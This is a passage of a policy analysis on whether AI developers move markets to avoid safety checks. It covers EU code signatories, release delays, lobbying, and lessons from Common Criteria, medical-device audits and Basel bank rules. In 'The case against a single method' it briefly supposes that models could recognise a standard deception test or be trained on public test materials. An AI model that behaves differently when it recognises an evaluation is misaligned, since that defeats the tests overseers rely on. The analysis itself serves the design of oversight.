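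A developer could quite quickly change the country from which it offers a model, because a trained model is a file and so far easier to move than a steelworks. Moving its training would take years, because training new models requires data centres and researchers, which are harder to move.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, describes movement in the opposite direction. In what she calls the Brussels effect, companies adopt the EU's strict rules worldwide, even where no law obliges them to. She gives five conditions:

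- The market is too large to abandon.
- The regulator has the skill and power to enforce its rules.
- It is willing to set strict ones.
- The rules concern something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers.
- Companies find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere than to make a separate product for each market.

For AI, the last condition is the most doubtful. A developer can block a country, switch off a feature there, or launch there months later. Apple opened its iPhones to rival app stores in the EU in 2024 without doing the same in the United States. Safety evaluations are harder to divide by country because a developer trains one model for everyone. If outside biologists evaluating the model for the EU find that it helps with a dangerous step, that finding also holds in the United States. So evaluations of the model itself seem more likely to spread than rules on personal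 data or app stores. But only what the EU requires can spread this way, and it does not require anyone to verify the whole safety case.

*What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) compares the AI Act's reach abroad with that of the GDPR, the EU data protection law that is the standard example of the Brussels effect. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers both California's law and the EU code, which fits Bradford's account. But the framework only applies parts of OpenAI's existing policy to particular legal duties, and it doesn't show that EU law has changed how the company tests models for Americans.

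Critics of Bradford's theory point out that similar rules in two places do not prove that one caused the other. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that US state bills, the EU Act and companies' own frameworks are partly converging, and describes governments and companies as influencing each other. A lenient country can also influence a stricter one. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *AI report card update!* (2026) calls this the "Washington effect" and says it is clearest in the UK, where a year of promises produced little binding AI law.

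### How developers responded to the EU code

The EU code is the best test so far, because every developer had the same text and could refuse it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories, but not Meta. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports that signing brings less paperwork and more legal certainty, and that OpenAI also saw it as a way to grow in the region.

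Meta's refusal to sign the EU's AI code is the closest thing to arbitrage here. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) reports that Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta avoided the code's commitment to independent evaluators, but it did not leave the EU market and must still satisfy the Act by other means. Kaplan's quoted objections are too general to show whether that commitment influenced Meta's decision.

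xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did almost the reverse of what a race to the bottom in safety would predict. It signed the chapter on safety and security and rejected the other two. The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) quotes its complaint that those contain requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation", with copyright as the main example. Google signed everything but complained about copyright, exposed trade secrets and steps that slow approvals, according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI code of practice*. Of Google's complaints, those about approvals and secrets are the ones that could concern outside checks.

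Meta has also resisted a check at home that no law required. In June 2026 the Trump administration was pressing it to submit its AI for federal review, and *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Meta as the only major American developer that had not agreed. Its reasons are unclear, and it didn't need to move anywhere to decline. Meta later signed the White House Accord, which provides for an external auditor. When it launched its Muse product in the UK in November, it also agreed to a voluntary monitoring scheme, though this concerns privacy, according to the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026).

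### Why some models reach Europe late

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. Meta's rates were the highest, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

GovAI used public sources to judge the main cause of each of the 68 delays and non-releases, and tentatively attributed 56 to regulation. Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially the rules on training with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of the delays or non-releases. However, the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, so this finding is weak evidence about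 their future effect on releases.

The release of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus suggests that the obstacle was usually not the model's safety. Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model, reached EU users of Anthropic's web app 71 days late, but software developers in the EU could use it from the first day. A worry about the model's dangerous abilities would have applied to both groups.

The UK also complicates the decision rule, because it had fewer delays than the EU. It has similar data protection law and is a smaller market, so on size alone it should have had more. GovAI thinks the difference is probably because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. Uncertainty about what a rule requires can apparently matter more than market size.

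Some delays ended with the company changing its product. Google delayed the EU launch of its Bard chatbot after the Irish data protection regulator raised concerns, then released it with more transparency and new controls for users. Google also agreed to send the regulator a review after three months, according to Akin Gump's *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot Bard*. Meta put off its European chatbot in 2024, when the same regulator objected to training on people's public posts, Verdict reports. In both cases, the value of the market gave the regulator some leverage.

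Companies' explanations for slow launches deserve some caution. According to CEPA, many European policymakers believe companies slow their launches to make a political point, while the companies say they are being prudent. In 2026 Apple withheld its new Siri assistant from its phones in the EU. ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* notes that the exact reasons are unknown, though they seem to involve a dispute over how open Apple's systems must be. Apple also withheld the assistant from China, but not from the UK.

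A market with strict rules can also lose access to AI models because of another country's policies. GovAI reports that American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable and Mythos, and suggests that US security policy may now be a greater barrier to access for Europeans than European regulation.

### Lobbying instead of leaving

When a market is large, a developer usually gains more by lobbying to change the rule than by leaving. If $5 million of lobbying gave the developer in the worked example a one-in-three chance of avoiding its compliance cost of $20 million a year for five years, it would save about $33 million in compliance costs on average. Leaving the market would cost it $2 billion a year.

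Companies can threaten to leave as part of their lobbying, since governments rarely know a company's real costs. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes OpenAI warning that "regulatory arbitrage" would push AI development to places with minimal oversight. The paper is sceptical of this kind of argument and calls the supposed absence of AI rules in China largely a myth. The warning is also weaker as a prediction about Europe, because OpenAI signed the code and stayed.

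European developers lobby too. The French developer Mistral was among the companies that asked for a two-year delay to the AI Act, which the Commission refused, The Decoder reports. In the United States, a single national standard would stop developers exploiting differences between state rules, but it might also weaken checks.

Sorted by cause, the cases give little support to the idea that developers are already fleeing safety checks.

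| Case | Main issue | A response to safety checking? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta refuses the EU code | Legal uncertainty and the code's scope | Possibly in part |
| xAI signs one chapter | Copyright and transparency | No, it accepted the safety chapter |
| Meta holds out against US federal review | A check on its models | Yes, but for unclear reasons |
| Late or missing European releases, 2018–2026 | Mostly data protection | No strong evidence |
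| Apple withholds Siri in the EU | Probably the openness of its systems | No sign of it |
| Mistral and others seek a delay | The AI Act as a whole | Unclear |

However, developers have had few strict safety checks to avoid. On 29 August 2026, the EU's AI Office sent its first binding requests for information, some of them about independent external evaluations of models. The Commission has not named the recipients, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The next few European releases will therefore be better evidence of whether developers avoid strict checks than the previous 375. A delay of several weeks before an EU release would mean little, since a proper evaluation takes about that long. But if a developer had settled its data protection problems and still kept a model out of the EU after the Commission asked for an outside evaluation,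 that would be good evidence that it gave up the market to avoid a safety check.

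## Can one shared method prevent it?

A shared method can remove the incentive to move only if it covers the rules that make one country cheaper for a developer than another. Governments can share five things, shown here with the invented company and its biological safety case:

- **Vocabulary.** Every country means the same thing by "load-bearing claim" or "defeater".
- **Test procedures.** Testers everywhere put the same biology questions to the model, allow it the same number of attempts and score refusals in the same way.
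- **Required depth.** The countries agree which of the company's claims an outsider must verify, and with what access.
- **Reviewer accreditation.** They agree who is qualified to do the work.
- **Enforcement.** They look for violations equally often and punish them equally hard.

Vocabulary and test procedures are the easiest to share, because no government has to give up control over any decision. Sharing them also has the least effect on which regime a developer prefers.

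### Two countries with the same tests

Suppose countries A and B each regulate only the companies based there, so a developer could move from A to B and keep its customers. Moving would cost it $5 million a year, an invented figure.

Regime A requires an outsider to verify every claim the safety case depends on, which costs the developer $24 million a year, mostly by delaying releases. Regime B requires a short review that costs $4 million. Writing the safety case and running the tests costs $6 million in A and $4 million in B, until A adopts B's vocabulary and tests.

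| What the countries share | Yearly cost in A | Yearly cost in B | Gain from moving to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $30 million | $8 million | $17 million |
| Vocabulary and tests | $28 million | $8 million | $15 million |
| Also required depth | $28 million | $9 million | $14 million |
| Also enforcement | $28 million | $14 million | $9 million |
| Also reviewer accreditation | $28 million | $28 million | A loss of $5 million |

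Sharing the vocabulary and tests barely changes what a developer gains by moving from A to B. Copying A's rule on depth doesn't help much either if B doesn't enforce it. Suppose the fine for skipping the review is $50 million in both countries, but A checks every developer while B checks one in ten. A developer that skips the review in B then pays an average of $5 million in fines, far less than the $24 million the review costs. If B starts checking everyone but licenses reviewers who rush the work for $10 million, the developer still gains by moving. The gain disappears only when B also adopts A's standard for reviewers.

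Common tests can even make moving more attractive, because the developer can take its records with it. If common tests cut the cost of moving from $5 million to $2 million, the gain in the second row rises to $18 million, higher than when the countries shared nothing.

Mutual recognition, in which one country accepts assessments made under another's authority, adds a further risk. If A accepted B's short review, the developer could save $20 million a year without paying to move. Countries should therefore agree on depth, reviewers and enforcement before they recognise each other's reviews.

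### Common Criteria: recognition up to a cap

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls and operating systems. The manufacturer chooses and pays a commercial laboratory, and a government body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Since 2000, governments in the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement have accepted one another's certificates, up to a limit.

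The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. At EAL2, evaluators read a basic description of the design, repeat some of the manufacturer's tests and look for obvious weaknesses. At EAL4, they also study a more detailed design and some of the source code. According to *Updates from ICCC Include CCRA Revisions*, a 2013 conference report by the consultancy Corsec, the 26 member countries recognised certificates up to EAL4 and could refuse anything higher.

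A new arrangement lowered the general cap to EAL2 in September 2014, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by BSI, the German cybersecurity authority. Members also recognise certificates for products that evaluators have checked strictly against a "collaborative protection profile". This is a detailed set of requirements and tests that governments, manufacturers and laboratories write together for one type of product. Corsec reported that such certificates could reach EAL4.

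The official reasons for the change were comparability and cost. The Common Criteria Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement* called for better security without severely affecting the price or timely availability of products, and for recognition based on an "achievable common level". It reports that all members agreed the shared profiles would help make results repeatable and comparable, but two objected to the EAL2 limit for other products.

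Gerald Krummeck, who headed the German laboratory of the testing company atsec, was blunter in atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012). He inferred that some countries no longer trusted others' certificates at the old levels. A reader replied that the real problem was time and money, since some evaluations finished after the manufacturer had stopped selling the product. Both explanations may be right. Krummeck's employer sells evaluations, so it had an interest in keeping them thorough, but his account fits the committee's emphasis on comparable results.

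His colleague Helmut Kurth blamed weak supervision. In atsec's *One year after the Vision Statement* (2013), Kurth complained that the arrangement did not specify what skills laboratories and national certification bodies needed, or how to oversee them. He also recalled a discussion of whether evaluators of an open-source product could read its source code. One national body at first said no, because reading it would "destroy comparability". That rule would have made evaluations more alike only by making every evaluator ignore the same evidence.

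The shared profiles were slow to arrive. A year after the announcement, Kurth found 119 protection profiles on the official website, none of them collaborative. They exist now, and Common Criteria's *News and Events* invited comments until December 2025 on changes to the test activities for disk encryption. A detailed list of tests is possible for disk encryption because it does one well-defined job, but nobody could write such a list for everything a general-purpose AI model might do.

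The lowered cap suggests that governments could soon accept each other's results from fixed tests of AI, but would struggle to accept each other's verdicts on a whole safety case. That would be like recognising reports at AAL-1, the lowest of the AI Assurance Levels, and repeating any deeper assessment. A smaller group of European governments went further than the worldwide arrangement. They recognised certificates up to EAL4, and higher ones for smart cards and similar products, where their laboratories had long experience and met regularly to compare methods.

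Krummeck also compared evaluators to judges, who may reach different verdicts on the same facts but must explain their reasoning so that a higher court can check it. Governments could apply this to safety cases by requiring AI reviewers to give written reasons for each verdict, while accepting some disagreement. Without written reasons, a certificate can become "security theatre", which Anderson and Fuloria describe in *Certification and Evaluation* as a danger of certification generally.

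### Medical devices: one audit, five decisions

Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States run the Medical Device Single Audit Program, which began as a pilot in 2014 and became permanent in 2017. In a single audit, auditors check whether a manufacturer's procedures for designing, making and monitoring its devices meet an international standard, ISO 13485, and the five countries' own requirements. The auditors follow a common list of tasks and visit every year in a three-year cycle.

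The programme leaves little room for judgement about how serious a fault is. Auditors score each fault from 1 to 5:

- A fault with an indirect effect on the device's safety or performance starts at 1, and one with a direct effect starts at 3. The clause of the standard that the manufacturer broke determines which applies.
- The auditors add a point if they found the same fault before.
- They add a point if the manufacturer has no written procedure for the task, and another if it released a faulty device.

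One score of 5, or three scores of 4, means that the auditors must notify the regulators within five working days.

An AI version could work similarly. Suppose the company in the biological example has no written procedure for repeating its tests after an update, and has released an update that fails its own safety standard. The fault directly affects safety, so it starts at 3, and the missing procedure and the release bring it to 5. Auditors in different countries would probably reach the same score even if they disagreed about how dangerous the model was.

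Each country decides for itself whether to allow a device on sale. Canada has required most device makers to use the programme since 2019. The United States accepts the programme's reports in place of routine inspections, but still inspects a factory when it suspects a problem. The European Union takes part only as an observer.

The programme has spared manufacturers some duplicate inspections, but this is not evidence that it makes devices safer. Manufacturers still choose and pay their auditors, as the breast-implant maker PIP did. But the regulators jointly assess the auditing organisations, partly by watching them work. Kurth found that Common Criteria lacked this kind of supervision.

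This model would suit the compliance audits that Illinois will require, because auditors everywhere can use the same method to check whether a developer follows its own procedures. It would not settle whether the safety argument is good. If five governments shared the audit but judged the argument separately, a developer could still look for a government that accepts weak arguments.

### Banks: one formula, different answers

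In bank regulation, countries share a rule for the final judgement, but the regulated companies supply the inputs. A bank's capital is the money that absorbs its losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Since 1988, the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, has set minimum capital at 8% of a bank's assets, weighted by their risk. Reforms in 2004 let banks estimate those risks with their own models if their supervisor approved.

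These estimates affect how much capital a bank needs. A bank with €100 million in loans and an average risk weight of 50% needs €4 million in capital. If its model halves the risk weight, the bank needs €2 million for the same loans.

In 2013, the Basel Committee published the results of a test in which different banks assessed the same hypothetical portfolios. Fifteen banks calculated how much capital they would need for one portfolio, and their answers ranged from €13.4 million to €34.2 million. Differences between the banks' models explained much of this range, but so did differences between their supervisors, some of whom made banks multiply their results by a higher number than others did.

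In another exercise, 32 banks used the shared rule to estimate the risk of lending to the same governments, companies and other banks. They mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky each one was. For the most extreme banks, these differences could move a capital ratio of 10% up or down by as much as two percentage points, although most banks were closer together. The Committee also found that up to three quarters of the variation in banks' actual risk weights came from real differences in what they owned, so the shared rule was still useful.

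Reviewers of an AI safety case would probably disagree in a similar way about how doubtful its claims are. They might agree on which claim is weakest but not on how many need an in-depth review. Banks can correct their estimates as they learn over the years how many of their loans fail, but these reviewers have no comparable record of catastrophes to learn from.

The Committee responded in 2017 by limiting how much a bank can gain from using its own models. The bank's total risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. If the formula gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €50 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. A shared method for AI could similarly require every developer to undergo some checks, however confident it is in its safety case.

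Members of the Committee also review one another's national rules and publish grades for them. In December 2014, they rated the EU "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, and the United States "largely compliant". But the Committee has no legal power to make a member change its rules, so a government willing to accept the embarrassment can leave its rules as they are.

### What governments share on AI so far

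The international network of government AI institutes works mainly on test procedures. It started in November 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In its first joint exercise, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one of Meta's Llama models for general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. Later exercises covered ten languages and AI agents.

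Joint tests can show why two institutes get different results from the same model. One institute may word its instructions differently, allow more attempts or use another AI system to score the answers. Joint testing resembles the Basel Committee's comparison, but the network's published exercises compare tests rather than verdicts on a developer's safety case.

International standards also cover the easier parts. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 specifies the structure and contents of assurance cases, which include safety cases. Its 2011 edition states that it places no requirements on the quality of those contents. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages its AI systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 covers the bodies that certify companies against it. An accredited auditor could therefore certify that a developer has sound management procedures without verifying any claim about what its model can do.

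Governments have also begun to endorse independent checks, but in general terms. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluators with sufficient access, and coordinated standards. It also suggests exploring an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed it in September. The United States and China were not among these first signatories. Jefferson Public Radio reports that, according to Finland's foreign ministry, nearly 30 countries had signed by October. The statement does not define "sufficient access" or require any country to enforce it.

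The Paris Declaration of 9 November is more detailed. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and tests. They also plan to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and build a public collection of test materials. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

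The commitments on depth are much weaker. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in a way consistent with their existing practices. A company that already restricts its evaluators could therefore sign without changing anything. Signatories also commit to comply strictly with safety standards, but each national authority sets or recognises those standards, so two countries could follow the declaration faithfully and still require very different checks.

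Even its wording is not quite settled. The French president's office's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists verification among the areas that need immediate results, as does the Dutch copy. The Canadian Prime Minister's version, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), omits verification from that list and names six countries rather than nine. The versions may simply have been drafted hours apart, since the declaration remained open to new signatories.

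BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed the declaration, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The developers most likely to need the deepest checks are mostly based in those two countries.

Companies are meanwhile combining the paperwork for different regimes themselves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its safety framework under California's law and the public summary of its framework under the EU code. OpenAI uses the code's four types of risk, including harmful manipulation, while its thresholds for severe harm (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident) closely follow California's law. OpenAI also commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could invalidate that justification,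 which comes close to a safety case.

Using one document saves OpenAI work and makes its promises easier to compare, but the EU code still calls for outside evaluators and California's law does not. OpenAI says the document meets "baseline legal requirements" and that its practices can go further under its separate Preparedness Framework.

### The case against a single method

Many specialists would hesitate to fix rules for a science this young. If governments had agreed on a standard test for deception in 2024, developers might now be running a test that their models recognise. Regular revision is the usual answer, but it can be slow. Common Criteria's members announced a new approach in September 2012, ratified it two years later after 17 drafts, and planned three more years for the transition. An AI developer could replace its model many times in five years. It would be better to put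 the required access and depth of verification in the agreement, and the tests in an annex that a technical body can change within weeks. For example, the agreement might require testers to elicit a model's best performance, while the annex lists the current methods for doing so.

A single method can also give every country the same blind spot. Favourable reports from three national reviewers would then be much less reassuring than they look, because all three could have missed the same fault. Countries could reduce this risk by sharing a minimum set of tests and using their own methods for part of each review. They would also need to keep some tests secret, because a developer could train its model, deliberately or not, on the public test materials that the Paris signatories want to collect.

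Some critics worry that a minimum standard will become the most that anyone does. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law. Letting each country exceed the common minimum would help, but it conflicts with mutual recognition. If country A has to accept country B's reviews, a developer can avoid A's stricter rule by going to B. Countries could prevent this by recognising only the shared part of each other's reviews and remaining free to ask for more. A would then accept B's test results but could still send its own reviewer to examine the argument in the safety case.

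The largest developers may have too much influence over the method. Developers will help create the Paris framework, and manufacturers help write the profiles for Common Criteria. Developers' knowledge is necessary, because few outsiders know how frontier models work. But a large developer could favour tests that its own models already pass, or procedures that smaller competitors can't afford. Developers could advise on the tests without voting on the required depth, and the agreement could exempt companies far from the frontier. A public record of who proposed each rule would make self-interested changes easier to notice.

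The most serious objection to a shared method is that some countries may not join. O'Shaughnessy thinks an international framework for evaluating commercial AI will be very hard to create before the United States has a national one. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, is more optimistic and argues that medium-sized countries could combine their economic influence with California's to persuade the largest companies to follow common safety guidelines.

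Lametti's idea is plausible if the countries make the review a condition of selling a model there. A developer then cannot avoid the review by moving its headquarters, and when the combined market is large, complying costs less than moving and losing those sales. The coalition could also refuse market access until a developer hands over internal records that the member countries have no power to seize abroad. This would not work on a developer that sells nothing in those countries, or one whose government forbids it to hand over the records.

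### When would a shared method work?

The rules would not have to be identical. In the example of A and B, moving costs $5 million a year, so the developer would have no reason to leave A as long as complying in B cost at least $23 million. B could save money on paperwork or use a different test. Once A accepts B's reviews, however, even a small difference is worth exploiting, since the developer no longer has to move. A shared method would probably work under these conditions:

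1. The common minimum specifies claims and access, not just time. An outsider lists the load-bearing claims and verifies each one with evidence beyond the developer's word.
2. It applies to every developer that sells a model in a member country, wherever the company is based. It also covers the models that the developer uses internally.
3. Members accredit reviewers to the same standard, and developers cannot pick the most lenient one from another country. An outside body could assign them.
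4. Members check equally often and set penalties large enough to matter to a company with billions in revenue. Supervisors from other countries repeat a sample of each member's reviews and publish the results.
5. Each approval has an expiry date and lapses earlier if the model or its safeguards change materially. A technical body can revise the tests without renegotiating the whole agreement.
6. Members recognise only those kinds of finding on which their reviewers have been shown to agree.

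Countries without their own reviewers could still take part. Common Criteria has members that accept certificates but don't issue them, and Cyprus joined on those terms in August 2025. A small country in an AI scheme could likewise require a review from a member that conducts them. This would enlarge the combined market without giving developers another reviewer to choose from.

Governments could test the condition on recognition now, before they agree on any of the others. As the Basel Committee did with its portfolios, the network of AI institutes could give each member the same invented safety case to review. The case would contain 20 planted errors. If one institute found 17 and another 14, the difference could easily be due to chance. If a third found only 8, the other two would have good reason not to accept its reviews yet, and could look at which errors it missed.
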